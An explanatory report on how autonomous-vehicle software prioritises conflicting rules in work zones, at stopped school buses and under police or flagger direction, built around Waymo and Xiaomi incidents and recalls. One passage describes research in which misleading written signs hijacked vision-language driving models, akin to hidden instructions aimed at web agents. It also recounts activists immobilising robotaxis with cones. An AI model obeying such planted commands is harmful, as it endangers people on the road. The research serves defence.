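If the cone rule ranks highest, the car in the example stays in its lane whether the probability is 0.3, 0.5 or even 1, however long the queue. But it also stays in its lane if a person falls into the road and there is no time to stop, so it hits them even though the closed lane beside it is empty.

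Ranking collision avoidance first saves the person but makes the cones nearly irrelevant, because the software would apply the cone rule only when two paths had exactly the same collision risk, which almost never happens. If staying in lane carries a 0.3% risk of a collision and entering the closure carries 0.2%, the car enters the closure.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk. If q is a path's risk under a rule and γ is the acceptable level, the software compares only the excess:

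e = max(q − γ, 0)

With γ set at 0.5% for collisions, risks of 0.3% and 0.2% both fall below the threshold, so both have an excess of zero. Because the two options tie on collision risk, the car follows the cone rule and stays in its lane. If staying carried a 50% risk, the car would enter the coned-off area.

Each rule can also have its own measure of risk. The choice of measure matters for closed lanes because they are usually empty, so the average harm from entering one can look minor. Suppose 99 in 100 entries into a closed lane do no harm and the other does 100 units of harm. The average is 1 unit per entry. Conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, gives 20 units over the worst 5% of entries. Wongpiromsarn tried this measure on a simulated highway merge, but not on a work zone. The rules in the simulation covered collisions, braking by the car behind, following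 distance and comfort.

The two methods overlap more than they seem to. Chang and colleagues describe a score that gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. This works as long as a path either keeps or breaks each rule. If violations are measured by degree, a severe breach of a low rule can again outweigh a slight breach of a high one.

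### Rulebooks

Engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a more flexible method that they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. The rulebook ranks some rules above others and may leave some pairs unordered. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher rule that x violates less. If each rule has its own rank, the ranking is strict, and two outcomes are compared on the highest rule where their scores differ. The scores of rules that share a rank can be combined into a weighted sum.

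In one of their examples, there is an obstacle in the car's lane and the car has four possible paths. Path a runs into the obstacle. Path b squeezes past it within the lane, while c and d cross the lane line to leave more room, and d is the longest. The top rule is that the path must not be blocked. Keeping clear of the obstacle and keeping in lane rank below that, with no order between them, and path length ranks last. These rules exclude a and favor c over d, but they don't determine whether b or c is better. When the researchers ranked clearance above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the line to get around a parked vehicle, and when they reversed the order, it stayed in the lane and passed closer.

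A rulebook could also settle the example with the cones. It would rank hitting a person as the worst violation, crossing cones second, and hitting debris third. The car would then enter the closure to avoid a person but not to avoid a piece of tyre. If a worker were standing in the closure, both paths would break the top rule, and the car would take the one that did less harm to people. For this to work, somebody has to split "hazard" into two rules, and the car has to tell a person from a piece of tyre.

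Censi and colleagues also consider what a car should do after breaking a rule. If a speed-limit rule only records whether the car went too fast, a speeding car gains nothing by slowing down a little, so they score the time spent above the limit instead. Similarly, if the penalty for a closed lane is 40 each time the car crosses the cones, a car already inside gets no further penalty for continuing, but another 40 for crossing back. A penalty for every second inside would give it a reason to leave. Waymo's cars did continue through closures at freeway speed, though nobody outside the company knows whether their penalties took this form.

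Chang and colleagues, who formalised 19 driving rules for testing automated cars, built a similar incentive into their rule about leaving the drivable area. The score includes the area of the car that is outside, plus the square of the car's distance from the drivable area. Without the distance term, a car completely outside would get the same score however far away it was. But the rule covers a closed lane only if someone has removed that lane from the drivable area.

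### Overrides and exceptions

Crossing a double yellow line is not a violation when a flagger waves traffic across it, but a ranking of rules still treats it as a violation that may be worth committing. Some work on formal traffic rules represents such exceptions more directly. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that gives each base rule layers of exceptions. The base rule might be "do not cross a solid line", with an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle and logical formulas that state when the exception applies.

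If another rule merely outranks the rule against crossing the line, the car still tries to keep its violation small, so it may pass as close to the cones and the workers as it can. If the rule has an exception, crossing the line isn't a violation, and the car has no such reason to stay close. A rulebook that ranks "don't stay blocked" above "keep in lane" would also send the car into the oncoming lane whenever work blocked its own, unless it predicted a collision. An exception could require permission, so that the car crossed only after a flagger had stopped the oncoming traffic.

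Exceptions work only if someone has listed them. In a situation that isn't on the list, the base rule applies and the car stays behind the cones. A ranking of the rules still produces an answer in that situation. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an impossible situation, because a moving car has to do something even when every option is bad.

Handling exceptions also requires a logic in which new facts can cancel a conclusion. The software can conclude from a green light that the car may go, but it must withdraw that conclusion if it detects a flagger showing STOP. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) applies it to a different problem, adapting a car that complies with British rules to the rules of US states.

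### Who writes the order

The rulebook in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Many of those pairs never conflict. For most of the rest, the researchers would decide which rule takes priority by sorting the 200 rules into about a dozen ordered groups. But someone has to put each rule in the right group, including rules that have never conflicted.

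One of their experiments shows that an order that protects the company from blame can lead to a faster impact. They gave the planner two imaginary vehicles, which appeared 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, and crept toward the car. The car was going 9.5 meters per second and was allowed to brake only moderately, so it couldn't avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, the planned path stayed in the car's lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

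Censi and colleagues concluded that engineers shouldn't make such choices. They wanted national or global regulations, written after a public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to decide the rest. They were willing to learn some of the less critical priorities from data.

In the meantime, researchers have mostly had to rank the rules themselves. The cross-border study, for instance, sorts legal rules into four levels by how binding its researchers judged them to be. Chang and colleagues checked their rulebook against a public dataset of people's preferences between driving paths and found that the two agreed well. Such data can settle common conflicts but helps less with rare ones.

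For work zones, the law sets part of the order of priority, but the federal manual doesn't quantify how much collision risk justifies crossing a line of cones, so each company has to choose a threshold. Even if a company never discusses the choice, it ends up built into the software. Chang and colleagues give the example of a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, in effect putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

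### Why Waymo's cars left stopped school buses

Waymo's most detailed account of a priority error is about school buses. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving system had a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If the system determined that a car was blocking one, the car would move. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behavior. Then a release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system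 sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The worked example has the same structure. Suppose the penalty for leaving a stopped school bus is 40, and the penalty for blocking a bus is 100 times the probability that the car is in the bus's way. While the prediction software puts that probability at 0.3, the penalty for staying is 30, so the car stays and the low penalty for leaving does no harm. If a new version puts the probability at 0.5, the penalty for staying rises to 50 and the car leaves. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its software adds up penalties like this. A strict ranking with "don't block buses" on top would also fail when the prediction was wrong.

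The first case Waymo knows of came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded. In October, engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. On October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it between November 5 and November 17. On December 2, its Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

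Waymo filed the recall on December 10, covering 3,067 driving systems. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also improved behavior around school buses in other, unspecified ways.

The regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an inquiry in October after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how a Waymo came out of a side street and turned left across the front of a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. The car then passed the extended stop arm on the other side of the bus.

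*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that the Austin school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses 19 times in the first months of the school year. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. Five of the passes came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked the company to stop driving while school buses were picking up and dropping off children.

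### Violations after the fix

The district had counted 23 incidents by late January, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

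On January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

The car had stayed put, as the recall remedy intended, until a human agent gave it a wrong answer, so the incident doesn't show that the remedy failed. But somebody also had to decide whether an agent's answer should take priority over what the car's own cameras detect.

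The recall query that NHTSA opened on November 6, 2026, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess the software fix and look for the causes of the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

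Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified came after the fix, but the rate of violations could still have fallen a lot, though clearly not to zero. The faulty behavior had been on the road for about eight weeks when Waymo finished the update, and the query opened almost a year later. Even without the summer holidays, the second period has several times as many school days. Waymo's lack of citations since March is encouraging, especially if Austin's other buses carry stop-arm cameras like the one in the January incident. But a violation can go without a citation, so this doesn't prove that the violations have stopped.

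### Bug or specification gap?

One could argue that this was an ordinary software bug. An update introduced a bad prediction, engineers spotted the result in data from the road, and every car had a patch eight weeks after the first known case. Nobody at Waymo wanted its cars to drive away from stopped school buses. On this view, calling the problem a specification gap overstates a routine fault in a new release.

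The bad prediction was a fault, but the patch Waymo describes changed the priority. If staying put had ranked first all along, a car that wrongly concluded it was blocking the bus would still have waited. Under the old priority, even a correct prediction could have sent a car past the children. A car that stops nose to nose with a bus on a narrow street is in its way, but it still has to wait until the stop arm folds in. The better explanation is therefore a specification gap that existed before August 2025 and that the new prediction method exposed.

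That conclusion depends on what Waymo's engineers had specified. If their requirements gave priority to staying stopped and the code failed to follow them, the priority error was a bug. Rolling back the August release would not distinguish the two explanations, because the violations would have stopped either way. The following evidence would distinguish them.

| Evidence | If it was a bug | If it was a specification gap |
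|---|---|---|
| Requirements written before August 2025 | They put waiting for the school bus first | They put it lower, or don't cover the conflict |
| A simulation of the old priority logic as specified, in which the car really does block the bus | The car waits | The car leaves |
| Reviews of other pairs of rules | The specified order is right, and errors are in the code | More pairs have a wrong order or none |

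NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this in a December 2025 letter. It requested the criteria by which the car or a remote agent may decide to pass a stopped school bus, every related design change since March 2020 with the reason for it, and an explanation of the decision behind each violation. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA could use to compare the rate of violations before and after the fix.

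A similar simulation would help with the freeway closures. Engineers could give the planner the correct position of every cone and a correct prediction of every hazard, then check whether the car still enters the closed lane. If it stays out, the original fault was in recognition or prediction. If it enters, they should compare the planner's code with the written priorities. It may be enough to correct any mismatch and test every later release for the same error. But if the code follows the priorities, the priorities themselves are wrong, and engineers need to fix them and look for other conflicts that a future change in prediction could expose.

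## Obeying flaggers and police officers

Even a correct order of priority is no use to a car that hasn't noticed someone is giving it an instruction. When the flagger in the opening scene turns her paddle to SLOW and waves, the car's software has to make five judgements:

1. Is this person authorised? A safety vest, a paddle and a row of cones suggest that she is. But most workers on a site aren't directing traffic, so detecting a worker doesn't settle it.
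2. Whom is she addressing? She may be waving at the next lane, or at a dump truck that wants to back out.
3. What does the gesture mean?
4. Does it override the signal, or only the lane markings?
5. How long does it last? It may apply to one car, or to every car until she turns the paddle again.

If the software gets each of the five judgements right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of encounters. It therefore makes at least one mistake in about one encounter in 20. Many of these mistakes would be harmless; for example, a car that stops for a signal meant for another lane may lose only a few seconds. The law usually ranks officers and flaggers above traffic lights, but this helps only with the judgement about overrides, and only if the car gets the other judgements right.

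### Recognising gestures

American flaggers use a small set of official signals. Under FHWA's manual, a flagger stops traffic by holding out the STOP face of the paddle and raising her free palm above the shoulder. To release the cars, she shows SLOW and motions them forward. She also shows SLOW to make moving traffic slow down, and may move her free hand up and down with the palm facing the ground. A car that reads only the paddle can't tell whether SLOW means it should start moving or slow down.

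A single image often isn't enough, because a raised palm may be an order to stop or the middle of a wave, so researchers often classify a sequence of images. Many first reduce the person to a skeleton, a set of points for the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints. The car keeps moving while it watches the gesture, and at 25 mph it covers about 37 feet each second.

Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, published 250 skeleton sequences of actors directing traffic, each 16 to 90 seconds long. They trained eight neural networks to label the gesture at every moment, and their tests included actors and viewing angles that weren't in the training data. This is the right kind of test for a car that will encounter unfamiliar people, although a few actors can't represent all the ways people wave.

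Skeletons also reduce the effect of clothing. A network that receives only joint positions can't misread a gesture because the officer is wearing a raincoat, unless the coat made the software locate the joints incorrectly. But the network can't distinguish a uniform from a T-shirt, so the car still needs the original image to judge whether the person has the authority to direct traffic.

Police hand signals can also differ between countries. China's traffic police use eight standard signals, and *Visual Recognition of Traffic Police Gestures with Convolutional Pose Machine and Handcrafted Features* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to recognise them, which reached about 91% accuracy. A network trained only on those eight signals would have to classify an American officer's casual flick of the wrist as one of them, unless its designers had added a category for all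 other gestures.

Vision-language models don't need a fixed list of gestures, but so far they have done worse than systems that do. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested several of these models without training them on traffic gestures, using one dataset of acted gestures and one from real traffic. The models' F1 scores for classifying gestures ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 when human experts' descriptions replaced the models' own. Even the experts' descriptions led to many errors, so some gestures are probably hard to classify from words alone.

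These results don't show how well a robotaxi does, because Waymo can train on its own recordings and newer general models may be much better. The scores also mainly measure whether a model recognises what a gesture means. A network could recognise every gesture correctly and still obey the wrong person or discard the instruction too soon.

### The officer who was hidden from view

The crash behind Waymo's November 2026 recall on manual traffic control probably happened because the car didn't retain an officer's instruction for long enough. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers summarises the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the officer had presumably told the car to wait.

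The recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet, like the one for closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the remedy improves how its cars respond to manual commands from police or other emergency personnel at intersections. It completed the software update on November 6 and filed the recall 13 days later. Press accounts of the filing leave out what the update changed, what blocked the view, and when and where the cars collided.

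One federal crash report describes a similar event, though no public source links it to the recall. In May 2026, according to the copy published by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel approached an intersection in Austin where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. An officer had directed another car to enter from the side. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars hit each other. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and mentions no injuries. Waymo marked the car as within its operational design domain.

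At an all-way stop, a driver stops and then goes once the cross traffic has cleared. The Waymo may have applied that rule and ignored the officers. It may also have mistaken an officer's wave to the other car for one meant for it, or correctly obeyed a wave that conflicted with another officer's. The report doesn't mention a signal to the Waymo or a blocked view, so we can't tell from it which judgement failed. If this was the collision behind the recall, Waymo took more than five months to finish the update.

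It is easy to see when traffic may pass a stopped school bus, because the red lights go off and the stop arm folds in. But an officer can end an order with a small hand movement, which a passing truck may hide.

### How long to remember a stop order

An invented model shows why memory matters. Suppose the software's belief that a stop order is in force is 0.95 while the officer is visible, and halves every 3 seconds once something hides the officer. After t seconds,

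belief = 0.95 × 2^(−t/3)

The belief falls below 0.5 when

t = 3 × log₂(0.95 / 0.5) ≈ 2.8 seconds

A 40-foot city bus moving at 5 mph takes about 5.5 seconds to pass a given point. If the car treats the order as over once its estimated probability that the order still holds drops below 0.5, the bus can block its view of the officer long enough for that to happen, even though the officer's hand hasn't moved.

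The rate of decay reflects an assumption about how long officers' stop orders last. If an order has the same chance of ending at every moment, halving the belief every 3 seconds makes sense only if orders last about 4 seconds on average. If they average 30 seconds, the belief should halve about every 21 seconds.

The 0.5 threshold is a second assumption. If driving off against an order is 20 times as bad as waiting after the order has ended, the car should wait until its belief that the order still holds falls below 1/21, or about 0.048. The table shows how long it would wait after losing sight of the officer.

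| Average length of an order | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 90 seconds |

Software without any memory would do worse than every case in the table. If it processed each image separately, it would lose the officer's order as soon as the bus covered the officer. While the bus blocks the view, the car would detect nobody whether or not the officer was still there, so "no officer detected" should not change its estimate of whether the officer is present. If the car can clearly see the spot where the officer stood a moment ago and it is empty, that is strong evidence that the officer has moved.

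Even a car that perfectly remembers an officer's order to stop would cause trouble if it waited for the officer to release it. The officer may walk away behind the bus, and the car would then block the intersection. It therefore needs other evidence that the order no longer applies, such as traffic in its own direction moving again under a working signal.

A wave to proceed should expire faster than an order to stop, because the officer may raise a hand to stop traffic while hidden from the car. With the same penalties as before, the car should drive on only if it is more than 20/21, or about 95.2%, sure that the permission still applies, so even the starting belief of 95% would fall just short.

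### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On Friday, November 6, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers used patrol cars instead of hand signals to give a Waymo an order. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* places the incident on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard, just south of San Francisco. The officers were holding back traffic to clear debris from the freeway, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break.

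In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan writes that a traffic break usually begins when one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. He has seen a single officer control six lanes this way.

The Waymo reached the stopped traffic and tried to get around it. A passenger in the front row filmed it edging toward an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitating. Rivers reports that it also drove briefly onto the shoulder. One officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo moved back into line. CHP said that several officers had used their cars to block it, and that the agency had no contact with Waymo about the incident before or after it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that nobody was hurt.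 The attempt became one of the reasons for California's freeway ban.

Barmann also writes that the car "couldn't recognize" the blockade, which may be right, but the video can't prove it. The software may have identified the patrol cars and treated them as slow vehicles to go around, which is often a sensible response to a blocked lane. The hesitation is equally consistent with software that was choosing between stopping for the police and taking the open road, and with software that had not yet determined whether the car would fit through the gap.

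Recognizing police authority was probably the easiest judgement here, since the patrol cars were marked. It was harder to work out what the officers wanted drivers to do. At a crash scene, police cars with flashing lights may be protecting one lane while traffic passes slowly in the next. In a traffic break, the same cars and lights mean that nobody may pass. Because the police have cleared the freeway ahead, a planner that looks for free space would find plenty of it where the car isn't allowed to go.

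Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one. He stayed behind the police anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with lights on clearly didn't want to be passed. He argues that driving is partly a social behavior, in which people infer what others want even when no written rule covers the situation. A Reddit user whom Potter quotes called such incidents interesting corner cases and this one "just something that needs more improvement". Both views are reasonable, but traffic breaks are rare only for an individual car. The highway patrol runs them routinely, and a large fleet on California's freeways will keep encountering them.

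Hogan doubts the Waymo would have hit anyone if it had got through, because the cars are good at avoiding objects. The main danger is that people clearing debris may rely on the police to keep the road empty and so not watch for cars.

Waymo finished its manual-control update the same day. The recall concerns intersections, so the freeway attempt provides little evidence about whether the update works.

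### Obeying without authority

A car can also obey too readily. In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposed the spread of robotaxis, began placing traffic cones on the hoods of cars from Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The cars stopped and generally stayed put until someone removed the cone. They may have treated the cone as an obstruction rather than an order, but either way, a person with no authority over traffic could immobilise a car.

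Stopping is usually the cautious choice, and one stopped car does little harm on a quiet street, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance can do much more. Designers also can't simply make the software ignore cones, because cones mark closed lanes.

If a vision-language model helps drive a car, strangers can also influence the car with written signs. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs with misleading commands in scenes that such models had to interpret. In tests with simulated driving, drones and a small robotic vehicle, the models often followed the signs even when this led to an unsafe action. A model that reads road signs can't ignore all text, because some signs, such as DETOUR, give legitimate instructions. It has to determine whether a sign has authority, much as a software agent must when a web page contains hidden instructions.

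The experiments are weak evidence about today's robotaxis. A robotaxi has a map, other sensors and separate checks on its path, so a misleading sign would have to get past more than one model. The results matter more for companies that rely more heavily on a single model to both read signs and choose the path.

In 2024, NHTSA investigated Waymo's cars for a list of behaviors that included ignoring people authorised to direct traffic. The list did not include obeying people without that authority.

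### The trade-off between the two errors

Suppose the software gives everyone who gestures at the car a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to have authority to direct traffic, and the car obeys anyone who scores above a threshold. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Officers and flaggers ignored, out of 100 | Bystanders obeyed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
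| 0.9 | 30 | 1 |

After a crash in which a car ignored an officer, engineers might lower the threshold for obeying a person from 0.6 to 0.3. The cars would then ignore 80% fewer officers but obey nearly four times as many bystanders, because the change wouldn't make the software any better at telling the two groups apart.

Gesturing bystanders may also be far more common than officers and flaggers. Suppose a car meets 20 of them for every officer or flagger. At a threshold of 0.6, it would obey 90 of 100 officers and flaggers, but also 160 of 2,000 bystanders. Almost two-thirds of the people it obeyed would have no authority, even though it would ignore 92% of bystanders.

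Setting a different threshold for each command could soften the trade-off. Stopping for a bystander usually delays the car by a few seconds, while driving through a red light for one could kill someone. A car could therefore stop for anyone who scores above 0.3 but cross a red light only for someone who scores above 0.9. It would then fail to obey 30 of every 100 officers who waved it through a red light, holding up the traffic they were trying to clear. A low threshold for stopping also makes it easy for a prankster to immobilise the car.

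Better evidence can reduce both errors. A patrol car parked beside the person, cones that lead to where they stand, and a signal that has gone dark all make it more likely that the person has authority. Other drivers' behavior is also evidence. On Interstate 280, a row of stopped cars showed how people had understood the police. But other drivers can be wrong too, as when five other vehicles passed the stopped school bus in Austin in January.

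A test of Waymo's November update would therefore need to measure, before and after the change, how often its cars ignore officers and flaggers and how often they obey people without authority. If only the first rate fell, the company might only have lowered the threshold for obeying a person's signals.

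## Stopping, asking for help and being told in advance

A car that can't tell whether a gesturing stranger has authority, or which side of the cones is open, can stop or get a human to decide instead of guessing. It may also avoid the problem if someone has told the company about the road work in advance.

### Noticing trouble and stopping

To stop at the right time, the software has to estimate its own uncertainty, compare the estimate with a threshold, and find somewhere to stop. The car then reaches a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules for automated cars, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

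The estimate often comes from the network that interprets the scene. A network that classifies lanes as open or closed typically gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a is the score for "open" and b the score for "closed",

p(open) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the network's scores are 4 for "open" and 0 for "closed", the formula gives a 98% probability that the lane is open. But the formula only compares the two categories. Striped panels of an unfamiliar type may barely affect the scores, while the clean asphalt behind them raises the score for "open". The network then outputs 98% for a scene unlike anything in its training data.

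Engineers can test whether a network's confidence scores are calibrated by collecting the scenes it scored at 98% and counting how often it was right. A network can pass this test while failing in every work zone. Out of 10,000 such scenes, a well-calibrated network gets about 200 wrong. If 50 of the scenes are work zones, all 50 could be among the errors.

A common improvement is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. The probabilities below are invented.

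| Scene | Probability of "open" from five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open lane | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Closed lane, networks disagree | 0.95, 0.15, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Closed lane, networks share a mistake | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 |

A car that stops when its networks disagree would stop in the second scene but not in the third. Networks trained on the same recordings lack the same examples, so they can all make the same mistake.

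Engineers could make the car stop at weaker signs of doubt, but a large fleet would then stop very often. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars drive over four million miles a week. At an average of 20 mph, that is 200,000 hours. If the software checked its confidence once a second and raised a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, the fleet would make 7,200 needless stops a week.

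Those stops can be dangerous. California's definition doesn't require the car to leave the traffic lane, and in a work zone the crew may have closed the shoulder too. If a car stops for ten minutes in the only open lane of a freeway that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 vehicles line up behind it. If they queue in two lanes, at 25 feet per vehicle, the line reaches back 2,500 feet, about as far as the second warning sign. Drivers arriving at 65 mph may meet stopped traffic before they pass most of the signs meant to slow them down.

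A car that has already entered a closed lane has a harder choice. Stopping keeps it away from workers farther along but may leave it where trucks pull in and out of the site.

### Handing over to a driver

A car with driver assistance has a human behind the wheel, so it can hand over control instead of stopping. It first has to detect the problem and sound a warning. The driver then has to look up, understand the scene and act while the car keeps moving.

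On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was using driver assistance on an expressway in Anhui province, in eastern China. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* gives the carmaker's account. Construction had closed part of the road and diverted traffic to the opposite side. The car was going 116 km/h (72 mph) when it detected an obstacle, issued an alert and began to slow. The driver took over, kept braking and steered, but the car hit a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h. Three university students died.

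No more than three seconds passed between the warning and the impact, according to TechNode (2025). If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, its average speed was 106.5 km/h, or 29.6 meters per second. The distance available was therefore at most about

29.6 × 3 ≈ 89 meters

To stop from 116 km/h (32.2 meters per second), a driver needs distance for reacting and distance for braking. TechNode cites an average reaction time of 2.3 seconds, which it attributes to NHTSA. With hard braking of 7 meters per second squared, a reasonable value for dry pavement,

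distance needed = 32.2 × 2.3 + 32.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 74 + 74 = 148 meters

The driver needed about 59 more meters to stop. A driver with an average reaction time who braked with full force would have hit the barrier at about 104 km/h. The actual impact was slower, so either this driver reacted faster than average or the car's own braking helped.

Full braking at the moment of the warning would have stopped the car in 74 meters, just short of the barrier, but only the car could have reacted that quickly. Xiaomi said its automatic emergency braking worked at up to 120 km/h for a stationary vehicle at night, so the car might have braked for a parked truck at the speed it was going. But TechNode reports that the system did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails, because reacting to them could cause false braking.

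This calculation is sensitive to the warning time. If the driver had two seconds instead of three, the car was only 59 meters from the barrier and would have hit it at about 50 km/h even with instant braking. The figures also come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how people understood the crash. Liao and colleagues say the car failed to decelerate, while Xiaomi says it slowed before the driver took over.

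The driver was legally responsible for watching the road throughout. Xiaomi's data indicated that she was slightly distracted and took her hands off the wheel at some point in the eight minutes before the crash. That may have slowed her response, but an attentive driver who relied on the alert would also have had too little time. At 116 km/h, the alert had to come at least 4.6 seconds before the barrier to leave room for an average reaction and hard braking. Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking control, during which a car at that speed travels 322 meters.

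In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over a safety risk in their driver assistance system, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025). A software update can help the car detect barriers sooner, but a warning that depends on seeing the barrier will come later than one based on signs or a map of closures.

### Advice from a control room

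A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so its requests for help go to a person elsewhere. California's rules distinguish remote assistance, which leaves the driving system in control, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

Waymo uses only remote assistance. Its agents answer specific questions from the driving system, which can reject their advice, and they don't watch the cars continuously. The trucking company Aurora works in a similar way. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an "unusual road closure" as an example of when a truck might need a human's judgment. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla, by contrast, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on seven companies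 from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Delay on the data link matters much more for remote driving than for answering a stopped car's question. With a quarter of a second each way, a car at 10 mph moves about 7 feet between sending an image and receiving the operator's command, not counting the operator's reaction time. A stopped car that needs to know whether a lane is closed can easily wait half a second. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to those abroad. These figures exclude the time a car waits for an available agent and the time the agent takes to understand the scene.

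All seven companies told Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that runs through a wall it has detected. But it asks for help when it is unsure, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, as with the school bus in Austin. The companies also refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how often the answers are wrong.

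### The cones in Chandler

An earlier case in Chandler, Arizona, in May 2021 shows how one piece of bad advice can confuse everyone involved. The passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the 41-minute trip, and *CNN Business* reported it in a story that ABC 17 News carried as *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

1. The car paused at a stop sign instead of turning onto a street lined with cones. A Waymo employee sent guidance to revise its path, which the company later called "improper".
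2. The car made the turn, then stopped and blocked part of a lane. After four minutes it backed up and blocked more of it, and other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get past.
3. A construction crew removed a cone from its path, but the car stayed where it was.
4. A few minutes later it drove off while a Waymo worker was telling Johnson that roadside help was coming. "Are we moving?" the worker asked.
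5. It stopped again among more cones. When the roadside crew arrived, it drove away once more, but only a short distance. A human driver then took over.

Waymo confirmed that the wrong guidance had made it hard for the car to resume its route. The company declined to explain what was wrong with the guidance, so the cause of the later starts and stops is still unclear.

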